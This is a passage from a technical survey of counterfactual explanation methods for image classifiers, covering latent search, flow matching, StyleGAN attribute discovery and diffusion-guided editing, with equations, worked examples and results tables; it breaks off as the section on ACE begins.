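Here c₀ is the original image's bin and x_δ is the edited image. L_rec requires the network to return the original when no change is requested. L_cyc requires edits to be reversible. For example, if the network removes a man's glasses and is then given the original score as its target, it should restore the same man with the same glasses.

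Because the generator is trained with the classifier's score, it edits an image in one pass and cannot stall halfway. But each new classifier needs a newly trained generator. The divergence also rewards any change the classifier responds to, visible or not, so the discriminator has to keep out adversarial patterns. The generator also returns only one series of images for each original. *DISSECT* (2021) describes this as finding only one pathway to switch the output, and tests a modified version whose generator takes an extra input that selects among several. The original group later applied the approach to chest X-rays, which are covered with the medical classifiers.

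### Several answers, and less obvious ones

If a smile classifier wrongly calls a face "serious", an edit that widens the smile does not explain the mistake. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call such explanations trivial in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, and designed their method, DiVE, to find explanations that involve other attributes, such as sunglasses or hair colour.

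DiVE returns to latent search, using a VAE trained to give each latent number its own visible property. The VAE needs no labels and doesn't have to see the classifier's training data. Instead of one change to the latent list, DiVE optimises several at once, ε₁ to εₙ. A cross-entropy loss pushes each edited image x̃ towards the target class, and two further losses shape the set:

$$L_{\text{prox}}=\|x-\tilde{x}\|_1+\gamma\|\varepsilon\|_1\qquad L_{\text{div}}=\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i^{\top}\varepsilon_j}{\|\varepsilon_i\|\,\|\varepsilon_j\|}\right)^{2}}$$

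The proximity loss sums the absolute changes in the pixels and latent values, which favours changing a few latent values and leaving the rest unchanged. The diversity loss is zero when the changes are orthogonal and grows as they become more alike.

That alone doesn't prevent trivial answers, because several latent numbers may each control part of a smile. DiVE therefore estimates how strongly each number influences the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix. For a classifier with two classes, the diagonal entry for latent number k is the average of p(1 − p)(∂logit/∂z_k)², where p is the score. At p = 0.77, a number that moves the logit by 0.5 per unit gets an entry of 0.044, while one that moves it by 0.1 gets 0.0018. DiVE sorts the numbers by influence and gives each edit a separate group, so most edits can't change the most influential numbers. Another version groups numbers that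 act together on the classifier and gives each edit one group.

The paper illustrates the point with a bald man and four edits that all change the classifier's answer. One edit gives him hair, but only the edits that leave him bald expose a weakness. Whether an edit is trivial, however, depends on what the engineer already knows. A widened smile is informative to someone checking that a smile classifier responds to smiles at all. Rodríguez and colleagues also acknowledge that, in general, nobody can recover the true independent properties behind a set of images without further assumptions. Changing a latent number labelled "hair" may therefore change something else in the image too.

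*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) compares the published results for these methods with those of its own diffusion-based method, DiME. The images were CelebA faces at 128 by 128 pixels, with one classifier for smiling and one for youth. The two measures are FID, which compares the statistics of edited and real images (lower is better), and the share of edited faces that a face-recognition network still matched to the original person. xGEM+ is a variant of an early latent search method.

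| Method | FID, smile | FID, young | Same person, smile | Same person, young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xGEM+ | 66.9 | 59.5 | 91.2% | 97.5% |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 35.8 | 53.4 | 85.3% | 72.2% |
| DiVE | 29.4 | 33.8 | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| DiME | 3.17 | 4.15 | 98.3% | 95.3% |

The measures cover only successful edits, so they don't show how often a method failed. Among the older methods, DiVE did best on both measures. In the "young" test, the network classified more than a quarter of the faces edited by Progressive Exaggeration as a different person. The diffusion model's tenfold lead in FID explains why much of the field moved away from VAEs and GANs after 2022.

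### Flow matching

The latest work on latent search uses flow matching, a way to train a network that moves points gradually from one distribution to another. Training picks a starting point z₀, usually random noise, and an end point z₁, such as the latent list of a real image. It then picks a time t between 0 and 1 and places a point on the straight line between them:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,z_1\qquad\qquad \min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(z_t,t)-(z_1-z_0)\big\|^2$$

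If z₀ is 2 and z₁ is 6, the velocity along the line is 4, and the point at t = 0.25 is 3. The network v takes only the point and the time as input and learns to predict the velocity. Where many lines pass close together, it learns their average velocity. To generate an image, one starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. Following it backwards in time from an image leads back to the image's noise.

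LeapFactual uses a flow in the latent space of an existing VAE or GAN, with the classifier's predicted class as an additional input. To turn a handwritten 9 into a 7, the method runs the flow backwards under the label "9", which removes the information the label supplies and leaves mainly the writer's style. It then runs the flow forwards under the label "7" to produce a 7 in that style. Cao and colleagues prove that, for an ideally trained flow, the backward run removes exactly the class information.

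One complete trip would replace the old digit with a typical 7, which is a larger change than is needed to flip the classifier's label. The method therefore makes many partial trips and checks the label after each one. The search uses only the classifier's labels, so it cannot stall for lack of a useful gradient. On Morpho-MNIST, 98.7% of the edits reached the target class, compared with 82.8% for the basic search and 94.2% for a VAE conditioned on class labels. The digits also kept their shapes better, with an average relative error in area of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the basic search and 0.26 for the conditional VAE. These errors are measured against the VAE's reconstruction of the original digit, so they exclude any distortion the reconstruction introduced.

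Optional extra trips push the image past the classifier's boundary, towards clearer examples of the target class. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained a weak classifier on a fifth of a set of about 18,000 galaxy photographs and a stronger one on the full training set. The strong classifier accepted only 47% of the ordinary counterfactuals made for the weak one. After 25 extra trips it accepted 82%, while LPIPS rose from 0.065 to 0.132. Adding the clearer images to the weak classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, whereas adding the ordinary ones lowered it to 79.7%.

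For an audit, though, the ordinary images may be more revealing. An edit that fools the weak classifier but not the strong one points to a mistake in the weak one, and the extra passes tend to replace that edit with typical features of the class.

A third experiment turned neutral faces into smiling ones at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, labeled the images in place of a human annotator. After 20 partial trips, 99.3% of 1,024 faces received the target label. The generator produced all of the faces, so the experiment did not involve reconstructing real photographs.

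### Moving straight from one image to another

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow in pixel space to turn an image of one class into an image of another, with both class labels as inputs. It uses a VAE only during training, to find the most similar image of the target class for each starting image in a batch, and the flow learns to move from one to the other. A second loss penalises the flow if the classifier doesn't give the target class to the image slightly further along the path.

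The tests used MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels and CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 colour photographs of ten kinds of object. On MNIST, 99.6% of CounterFlow's edits reached the target class. LeapFactual's edits stayed closer to the original class but looked less like the target class. On CIFAR-10, CounterFlow reached the target in every case, and its edits had an FID of 62.5 to real images of the target class (lower is better). C3LT, a GAN-based method that needs a separate set of networks for every pair of classes, reached the target in 99.0% of cases with an FID of 115.0. FastDiME, a diffusion-based method, flipped only 16% of the images and needed about 900 times as much computation per image as CounterFlow.

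Both parts of the training mattered. Without the classifier loss, only 68.9% of the CIFAR-10 images changed class, and with that loss alone the images were far from realistic. Replacing matched pairs with random ones did little harm on CIFAR-10, where 99.9% of the edits still succeeded, with an FID of 63.3. When Sevellec and colleagues explained an adversarially trained classifier, the success rate fell to 83.5% but the FID improved to 55.7. This fits the earlier finding that robust classifiers yield more recognisable changes.

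The scores are weaker evidence of minimality and realism than they appear. The paper measures closeness to the original by comparing the whole set of edited images with the whole original class, so an edited frog could score well without resembling the frog it came from. On MNIST, the FID uses features from the same classifier that the images are meant to explain, so an edit that fools the classifier may also distort the score. In most of the example paths, the class flips early and the remaining steps only make the new object more convincing, so the final image of a ship contains many changes that were not needed to flip the class.

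Neither flow-matching paper trains a classifier on a planted shortcut and checks that the counterfactuals reveal it, though Singla and colleagues and Rodríguez and colleagues both ran such experiments years earlier. There is good evidence that the newer methods change the class without stalling, but much less that they do so by changing the features the classifier relies on.

CounterFlow was tested on small images because training it in pixel space on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes and therefore 999,000 ordered pairs of classes, needed more computing power than the group had available. C3LT would need 499,500 models for ImageNet. LeapFactual needs less computation because it works in a low-dimensional latent space, but Sevellec and colleagues judged that this would introduce reconstruction artefacts even on CIFAR-10, so they left LeapFactual out of that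 comparison. CounterFlow avoids reconstruction error in the edit itself, but so far only on thumbnail-sized images.

### Changing one component at a time

With flow matching, an edit still changes many properties together. The latent gradient Jᵀ∇f is usually nonzero in every latent coordinate, so each step of the basic search changes all of them. A flow that replaces all class-related information also changes many properties at once, because it has no separate control for each one.

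One response is to restrict the directions in which the search may go. Li and colleagues project the latent gradient onto StyleGAN directions that alter, for instance, the shape of a face and leave its colour alone, an approach that belongs with the StyleGAN methods of the next section. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the search with a formula. The method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier with weights w, to imitate the original classifier in the latent space of a large pretrained image model. For any single component with direction v_k, it then computes the step that exactly reverses the probe's answer:

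$$\delta=\frac{-2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v_k}\,v_k\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w^{\top}(z+\delta)=-\,w^{\top}z$$

Suppose the portrait has a probe output of 1.2. If the glasses component has wᵀv_k = 0.3, a step of −8 along it removes the glasses and changes the output to −1.2. A component for background colour with wᵀv_k = 0.05 would need a step of −48 to change the output by the same amount. Each resulting image changes only one component, so a viewer can tell which component reversed the answer. A longer step means the probe depends less on that component.

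With a long enough step, the formula can flip the probe using almost any component, even an irrelevant one, and a step of −48 may well leave the range in which the decoder produces sensible images. The formula also guarantees a flip only in the probe. If the original classifier responds to a combination of glasses and grey hair that no linear probe can represent, it may still classify the edited image as "old", so each edited image still needs to be run through the original classifier.

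## Finding the attributes a classifier uses with StyleGAN

Changing one property of an image at a time is easiest with a generator whose internal numbers each control one visible property. StyleGAN2, a GAN that NVIDIA researchers released in 2019, has thousands of internal numbers that often work this way, although it isn't trained for this. Researchers have used these numbers to list the individual visible properties that affect a classifier's output.

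### Style coordinates

A traditional GAN feeds its random numbers into the first layer only. StyleGAN2 first converts 512 random numbers into another list of 512, called w, and each layer then computes its own list of scaling factors from w. These factors are the style coordinates. Each one scales a single feature map, a grid of activations that marks where some pattern occurs in the picture. To do this, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, adjust the layer's weights in two steps:

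$$w'_{ijk}=s_i\,w_{ijk}\qquad\qquad w''_{ijk}=\frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}(w'_{ijk})^{2}+\epsilon}}$$

Here i indexes the incoming feature maps, j the outgoing ones and k the positions in the filter, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first step multiplies every weight on feature map i by its style coordinate s_i. The second rescales the weights so that the output keeps roughly the same strength. A style coordinate therefore sets how much one feature map contributes relative to the others. If two maps each have a weight of 1 and a style coordinate of 1, both weights become 0.71. Raising the first coordinate to 3 changes the weights to 0.95 and 0.32.

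Changing one number in w rescales many feature maps, while changing one style coordinate rescales only one. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, say this is why single style coordinates often control single properties. They generated 500,000 faces, used 40 classifiers to label attributes such as grey hair, and measured how close each latent number came to capturing at most one attribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random input numbers scored 0.31, w scored 0.54 and the style coordinates scored 0.75.

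A StyleGAN2 that generates 1,024 by 1,024 pixel faces has 9,088 style coordinates, of which 3,040 affect only colour and have no local effect. Among the other 6,048, Wu and colleagues found 1,871 that consistently acted on one region, such as the hair or the mouth. In a model trained on bedrooms they found only 421 such coordinates out of 5,376, so results on faces may not carry over to other kinds of image.

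They also looked for coordinates that control attributes people have names for. For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one coordinate changed the attribute without visibly changing others. "Young" was not among the 16, but wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had its own coordinate. Separate controls are useful for explaining an age classifier, because a single control for "young" would change all the signs of age together and hide which ones the classifier uses.

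When Wu and colleagues searched directly for the style coordinates of real photographs, they got the most accurate copies, but later edits produced artefacts. Searching for w gave less accurate copies but more natural edits. As a compromise, they trained an encoder and refined its output with 50 steps of search.

### How StylEx trains its generator

A generator trained without the classifier may have no coordinate for the detail that the classifier depends on. The method in *Explaining in Style*, called StylEx, therefore trains a new StyleGAN2 for each classifier. An encoder E compresses the original image x into a list w. The generator G receives this list together with the classifier's output C(x), computes its style coordinates from both, and rebuilds the image as x′ = G(E(x), C(x)). Encoder, generator and discriminator train together, and the total loss has four parts:

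$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{reg}}+L_{\text{rec}}+L_{\text{cls}}$$

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\|x'-x\|_1+\text{LPIPS}(x',x)+\|E(x')-E(x)\|_1\qquad L_{\text{cls}}=D_{\text{KL}}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

L_adv is the usual GAN loss, which rewards realistic images. L_reg comes from Karras and colleagues and pushes the generator to change the image by the same amount for steps of the same size in w. This makes the stretching factors s from the previous section more equal, so the generator has less influence on which properties a search changes. L_rec keeps the rebuilt image close to the original in pixels, perceptual features and the encoder's output.

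L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs on the reconstruction and on the original. If the portrait scores 0.77 for "old" and its reconstruction scores 0.75, the loss is about 0.001. If the reconstruction loses the wrinkles and scores 0.5, the loss is about 0.17. Progressive Exaggeration uses the same divergence to push an edited image toward a requested score, while StylEx uses it to keep the reconstruction's score close to the original's. The generator therefore has to learn to draw whatever the classifier responds to, whether or not a person can see it.

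### How AttFind selects coordinates

Once the generator is trained, a procedure called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that move the classifier's output towards a chosen class. It starts with a set of images that the classifier puts in some other class and proceeds as follows:

1. For every image, it changes each style coordinate in turn, once up and once down, and records how much the classifier's logit for the chosen class rises or falls.
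2. It averages these changes over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
3. If a coordinate raises the average logit in both directions, it sets both averages to zero.
4. It adds the coordinate and direction with the highest average to its list.
5. It removes every image whose logit rose by more than a threshold t under that change, and returns to step 2 with the remaining images.

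It stops when no images are left or when the list has reached a set length.

Suppose the chosen class is "young" and the threshold is 1. The following invented example gives the changes in the logit for "young" for four portraits that the classifier labels "old". Image 1 shows the man in glasses.

| Change | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, down | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
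| Glasses, up | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Grey hair, down | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Grey hair, up | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Lighting, down | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lighting, up | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Brighter lighting raises the logit the most on average, by 1.5, but darker lighting also raises it, by 0.6. AttFind therefore drops the lighting coordinate for this round. Removing glasses has the next highest average, 1.2, so AttFind adds this change to its list. The change raises the logit by more than 1 for images 1 and 2, so AttFind removes them from the set.

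In the second round, AttFind uses only images 3 and 4. Changing the lighting in either direction still raises the logit, by 1.0 one way and 0.4 the other, so AttFind drops it again. Reducing grey hair now raises the logit by 1.6 on average, and AttFind adds it to the list. The increase exceeds the threshold for both images, so the procedure ends with two attributes.

The rule about direction removes coordinates whose effect would be hard to put into words, since "both more and less light make the face younger" explains little. But it can also discard a real dependence. For example, if a bird classifier scores a species highest when the beak is of medium length, either lengthening or shortening the beak could lower that species' score and raise another's.

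Removing explained images keeps the list varied. A fourth coordinate for the thickness of the frame, with changes of 1.9, 2.1, 0 and 0, would have a higher average over all four images (1.0) than grey hair, but its average would fall to zero once images 1 and 2 were removed. A coordinate for wrinkles with the same four changes would also be dropped, even though wrinkles are a separate property that affects the classifier. The list therefore uses few attributes to explain the images, and a property missing from it may still affect the output.

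To explain a single picture, StylEx can rank the attributes by their effect on that picture, which may give a different order from ranking them by average effect. It can also change attributes one at a time, each time choosing the one that moves the classifier most towards the other class, until the predicted class flips. In one example, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect, but together they changed the classification from "sick" to "healthy".

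### Flip rates and the retina result

"Explaining in Style" measures how often changing up to ten attributes flips a classifier's answer, using 1,000 random images for each of six classifiers. It compares StylEx with two alternatives that both use a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. One selects attributes with AttFind. The other uses the rule of Wu and colleagues, which picks the style coordinates whose average for images with a given label differs most reliably from the average for images in general.

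| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, generator trained without the classifier | Rule of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, with or without swelling | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

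On faces, almost all the gain comes from AttFind. The rule of Wu and colleagues can select coordinates that differ between old and young faces but have little effect on the classifier, because it does not check the classifier's response. Training the generator with the classifier added less than one percentage point, since an ordinary face generator already produces glasses and grey hair.

The retina classifier detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina whose signs are small and local. Training a generator only to produce realistic images does little to make it reproduce these signs. Without the classifier in training, all the generated retinas came out "healthy", so no coordinate could add or remove the disease and no edit could flip the classifier's answer. When the classifier is included in training, a copy that loses the signs changes the classifier's output,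 which raises the loss.

Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes rarely flipped the classifier's prediction. Changing 40 flipped it for 94% of the images, but a list of 40 attributes is a much less readable explanation than a single attribute such as glasses.

A flip rate of 100% also doesn't show that the changes are ones a person could name. For the retina, the evidence is that the top attributes matched known signs of the disease, and the researchers did not include retinas in their user study. (Later medical uses of StylEx belong with the medical classifiers.)

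### Whether people recognise the attributes

The user study had two parts. In the first, participants saw four animations, each showing one attribute changing in one image. The two on the left showed the same attribute, and participants had to pick which of the two on the right also showed it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attributes came from the top six for each classifier.

With StylEx, participants chose correctly 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98.3% for perceived age, 93.3% for cats and dogs and 91.6% for leaves. With coordinates chosen by Wu and colleagues' rule, the rates were 78.3%, 85%, 65% and 91%. In the second part, other participants described each change in a few words. For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions had a word in common. This was true of fewer than half of the comparison method's coordinates.

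These two tasks test whether people can recognise the attributes and tell them apart. Neither asked participants to predict the classifier's answer for a new picture, which someone who understands a classifier should be able to do. Recognisable attributes can also have little effect on the classifier's answer. Participants recognised the comparison method's leaf attributes 91% of the time, yet changing those attributes flipped the answer for only 14.6% of the leaves. Later studies that do ask for predictions belong with the evidence on human understanding.

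### What others could reproduce

Four students at the University of Amsterdam rebuilt the system in van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), *[Re] Explaining in Style*. Google had published AttFind and one trained model, for perceived age, but not the training code. Using the published weights, the students found the same leading attributes as *Explaining in Style*: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. They rank glasses third, while *Explaining in Style* describes the glasses coordinate as the top one for this classifier, so the order of such a list is less trustworthy than its contents.

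They also repeated both parts of the user study, with 30 people each. Participants matched attributes correctly 94% of the time for gender and 97.8% for age, close to the original figures. Their descriptions agreed less than before. About 90% of participants used the word "glass" for the glasses attribute, but for another attribute only 30% used the most common word, "tooth".

The students could not test whether classifier-specific training helps, the claim behind the retina result. The original training took about a week on eight GPUs. When they trained a small version on handwritten 8s and 9s, the reconstruction loss often got stuck. In the run they present as converged, the classifier labelled every digit "8", so the generator had in effect trained without a classifier. A separate replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, also had to rewrite the missing training code.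 Using StylEx on a new classifier means repeating this work, because each classifier needs its own generator.

### Choosing the property before the search

*Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* avoids retraining by using an ordinary StyleGAN2 for faces and choosing in advance which property may change. Li and colleagues describe the property with existing face-analysis tools. A face parser marks which pixels belong to the mouth, a landmark detector locates points such as the corners of the lips, and a face-recognition network measures identity.

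Let h be one such measurement, for instance the pixels of the mouth region, and J its Jacobian with respect to the style coordinates. Li and colleagues put the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with large eigenvalues, which are the directions that change the measurement most, in a set V, and those with eigenvalues near zero in a set W. To edit the mouth and nothing else, they look for directions that meet both conditions:

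$$\text{span}(V_{\text{mouth}})\cap\text{span}(W_{\text{rest of image}})$$

To change only the shape of the mouth, a direction must move the mouth's landmarks while keeping the other landmarks and the colours of the face fixed. One or two example faces were usually enough to find directions that also worked on other faces. The search then follows the classifier's gradient as before, but only along these directions.

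For a smile classifier, changing the shape of the mouth raised the score, but changing the skin colour produced no valid counterfactual, which suggests that the classifier does not rely on skin colour. AttFind cannot show that a classifier ignores a property missing from its list. For a classifier trained on the "attractive" label in CelebA, larger and darker eyes, redder lips and lighter skin raised the score. Li and colleagues suspect that this reflects the preferences of the people who labelled the photographs.

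However, the person running the test must think of the property and have a tool that measures it. Face parsers and landmark detectors exist, but no comparable tools exist for a retinal sign that nobody has described yet. Restricting the directions also cannot make the generator draw a lesion it never learned to draw. Li and colleagues report that some edits also changed other regions, and that directions for the outline of the face found on one portrait failed on others. They show example images but give no flip rates, so their results cannot be compared with those of StylEx.

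### Leaving the classifier out

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses no classifier, on the grounds that a search guided by one inherits its faults, such as a reliance on shortcuts. It compares two sets of images directly, for example brain scans with and without a tumour. An encoder turns each image into a StyleGAN2 code w, and a second network splits w into a common part c, meant to hold what both sets share, and a salient part s, meant to hold what only one set has. The two parts must add up to w.

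Without further constraints, the network could put nearly everything into c. Two opponents prevent this during training. One tries to tell from c alone whether a scan contains a tumour, and the other tries to predict s from c. The splitting network learns to make both fail. A counterfactual then needs no search:

$$\text{tumour added: } G(c_{\text{healthy}}+s_{\text{tumour}})\qquad\qquad \text{tumour removed: } G(c_{\text{tumour}})$$

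The last stage corrects the generator's intermediate feature maps to restore some of the fine detail that the code w alone loses. When each class has its own signs, as with two retinal diseases, the method uses two salient parts.

The split worked fairly well. A simple classifier told the two sets apart with 95% accuracy using s but only 58% using c, where chance is 50%. He and Gori scored the edited images with a classifier trained on real scans, which accepted 95.3% of the added tumours and 91.4% of the removals. The best diffusion-based competitor, ACE, reached 97.7% and 89.5%. He and Gori's images had a lower FID for both additions and removals, and each took 0.25 seconds to generate, compared with 16 seconds or more for classifier-guided diffusion methods.

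However, the edits were not the smallest, with an average pixel change of 0.021 for added tumours, seven times that of ACE. The healthy brain receives one particular patient's tumour, and the tumour's size and position do not depend on how much change the classifier needs.

More importantly, the image no longer explains a given classifier, because the classifier plays no part in making it. Suppose one hospital's classifier responds to the tumour and another's responds to a grey tone that one scanner gives to most of its tumour scans. Both classifiers would receive the same counterfactual image, and both predictions might flip. Leaving out the classifier does not remove the shortcut either, because the grey tone helps to tell the two sets apart, so the first opponent pushes it out of c and into s, together with the tumour. He and Gori acknowledge that their method, like similar ones, is not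 guaranteed to recover the true underlying factors and does not discover causes.

The method is therefore better described as showing how two sets of images differ. This can be valuable in medicine, where researchers may want to know what a disease changes, and the method also provides realistic test images that don't depend on the classifier being tested. He and Gori also gradually increase the salient part, s, and show that the classifier's score changes smoothly, but they increase all of s together. To learn which part of the difference a classifier uses, one would have to change the parts of s separately and record the logit each time, as AttFind does with style coordinates.

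## Generating counterfactuals with diffusion models

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier. A diffusion model trained once on unlabelled images can serve many classifiers, because each classifier only guides the model during image generation. The diffusion model also needs no encoder, because the edit starts from a noisy copy of the original image in which the face, pose and background are still recognisable.

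### Adding noise and steering the way back

A single formula gives the noisy copy at any step t:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here x is the original image, ε is random noise with a typical size of 1 in each pixel, and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. At α_t = 0.64, a pixel value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 plus noise with a typical size of 0.6. This noise is enough to hide a wrinkle two pixels wide, but it averages out to about 0.03 over a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, so the outline of the hair remains visible.

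The denoising network then works backwards. From z_t it predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the slightly less noisy image, and the algorithm draws z_{t−1} at random from that distribution. Guidance shifts the mean:

$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t)-\Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L(z_t),\;\Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

L is a loss that falls as the image gets closer to what the user wants, for instance the negative logarithm of the score for "young". The shift follows from Bayes' rule. The next image should be a plausible denoising step and also look young to the classifier, so one multiplies the two probabilities, or adds their logarithms. For one pixel with variance σ², the first logarithm is −(z − μ)²/(2σ²). If the second is linear in z with slope g, the sum peaks at z = μ + σ²g, which is the shifted mean. Augustin and colleagues note that the linearity assumption is hard to verify when the loss also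 includes distance terms.

The starting noise level limits how far the image can change. Jeanneret and colleagues varied it for DiME, the first method to use diffusion models for counterfactual images, on a process of 200 steps:

| Starting step | Flip rate | Average pixel change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.4% | 0.0406 | 20.2 |
| 60 | 97.9% | 0.0430 | 20.9 |
| 70 | 99.7% | 0.0479 | 23.2 |

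These FID values are far above the 3.17 that DiME scored on the full test because a small sample inflates FID. More noise gives the classifier more steps to steer the image, so more predictions flip, but less of the original image remains. Even at step 60, DiME redrew pendants and hands in slightly different shapes.

Stronger guidance has a similar effect. With a weight of 8 on the classifier's loss, the classifier's prediction flipped for 80.1% of the images. With a weight of 15, it flipped for 97.7%, but the FID was worse. DiME therefore tries 8, then 10, then 15, and keeps the first image that flips the prediction.

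### Clean images for the classifier

Most classifiers are not trained on noisy images, so their gradients at the noisy image z_t guide the diffusion model poorly. When Jeanneret and colleagues used these gradients, the classifier's prediction flipped for only 19.7% of images, compared with 8.6% when they added and removed noise without guidance.

DiME's remedy is to make a clean image at every step. The algorithm repeats the following from step 60 down to 0:

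1. It copies the noisy image z_t and denoises the copy all the way without guidance, which gives a clean image x_t.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss on x_t. The loss combines the classifier's logit for the target class with a perceptual distance from the original.
3. It uses this gradient to guide one denoising step of z_t.

The gradient belongs to x_t, but the shift applies to z_t. An exact conversion would mean backpropagating through up to 60 runs of the denoising network, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead solve the noising formula for x_t and treat the noise as fixed, so that a change in z_t changes x_t by a factor of 1/√α_t:

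$$\nabla_{z_t}L=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t}\big[\lambda_c L_{\text{class}}(x_t)+\lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}(x_t,x)\big]$$

At α_t = 0.64 the factor is 1.25. DiME raises the weight λ_c from 8 to 15 and fixes λ_p at 30. A small extra term penalises the pixel difference between z_t and the original image.

With this change the flip rate rose to 97.9%. A simpler variant, which reused the gradient of the original image at every step, reached 70.0%. Stopping the guidance as soon as the class flipped gave nearly the same flip rate as the full procedure (97.3%), but the average score for the target class was only 0.65, compared with 0.92.

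The method is slow because cleaning the copy takes 60 runs of the network at step 60, 59 at the next step, and so on, which adds up to 1,830 runs. Jeanneret and colleagues put the total at about 1,800 for one image.

DiME draws new random noise on each run, so repeated runs give different counterfactuals. The average LPIPS distance between five runs was 0.213, compared with 0.044 for DiVE, which has a loss that rewards variety. DiME's real advantage is smaller than this difference, because some of its variety comes from backgrounds that should not have changed.

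### A one-step estimate and a mask

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, replaced the inner denoising run with an estimate. At every step the denoising network already predicts the noise ε̂ in z_t, so solving the noising formula gives a guess at the clean image:

$$\bar{x}_t=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

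Suppose the pixel with value 0.5 received noise of 1 at α_t = 0.64, so that z_t is 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate of the pixel's original value is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575. The number of network runs now grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically.

The estimate of the clean image is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurred at high noise levels. Weng and colleagues argue that averaging also makes the gradient steadier than one from a single random image. In a two-dimensional toy example, their method, FastDiME, moved towards the target class faster than DiME. The blur matters more for a classifier that depends on fine texture, because the estimates in the early steps contain little of it.

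FastDiME also limits where the image may change. At each step it compares the estimate with the original, marks the pixels that differ most as a mask M, and resets everything else:

$$z_t'=M\cdot z_t+(1-M)\cdot z_t^{\text{orig}}$$

Here z_t^orig is the original image noised to the level of step t. The masking starts halfway through, when the estimate is sharp enough to compare. If the portrait's glasses are fading and the background has drifted slightly, the mask keeps the change to the glasses and restores the background. Because the mask depends only on the size of the difference, it can also discard a faint change across the whole image that the classifier relies on.

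### The cone around the classifier's gradient

For most standard classifiers, a clean image doesn't help because their gradients look like noise. DVCE, by Augustin and colleagues, adds the gradient of a second, adversarially robust classifier.

Let v be the gradient of the classifier being explained and w the gradient of the robust one. The cone is the set of all directions within 30° of v. If w lies inside the cone, DVCE follows w. If not, it follows the direction in the cone closest to w:

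$$u=\cos(30^\circ)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin(30^\circ)\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

where w_⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. If v points north and w points east, u points 30° east of north. A small step along u raises the explained classifier's score 87% as fast as an equal step along v, and half of the step's length also goes in the direction that the robust classifier favours. (The published formula multiplies u by its inner product with w, which reverses the step when the two gradients are more than 120° apart. Augustin and colleagues say that the step always raises the explained classifier's score, but that holds only below this angle.)

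It is less clear which classifier's decision the finished image shows. Luu and colleagues write that when the two gradients differ greatly, the counterfactual rests mainly on the robust model, but the explained classifier's gradient has the larger weight, 0.87 against 0.5. Its contribution may be nearly invisible, however. In the ladybug example, the explained classifier's gradient alone produced a score of 0.99 for "weevil" without visibly changing the insect. With the cone, the image shows a weevil and the score is again 0.99. The weevil's visible features may come almost entirely from the robust classifier, while a faint pattern from the other gradient may account for much of the rise in the score. The high score therefore doesn't prove that the explained classifier responds to the features a viewer sees.

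DVCE rescales each gradient to a standard length, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers. Augustin and colleagues used it on all of ImageNet's classes at 256 by 256 pixels. In a user study, 20 participants judged the changes meaningful in 62.0% of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4% for Boreiko's attack on robust classifiers and 38.7% for Blended Diffusion, an editing method adapted to the task. The images in this study explained a robust classifier, for which DVCE leaves out the cone, so the study did not test the cone. For three standard classifiers, the paper shows example images.

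### An attack through the denoiser

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, dispensed with the robust classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but puts the diffusion model in front of the classifier:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;L_{\text{class}}\big(F_\tau(x'),\,y'\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x)$$

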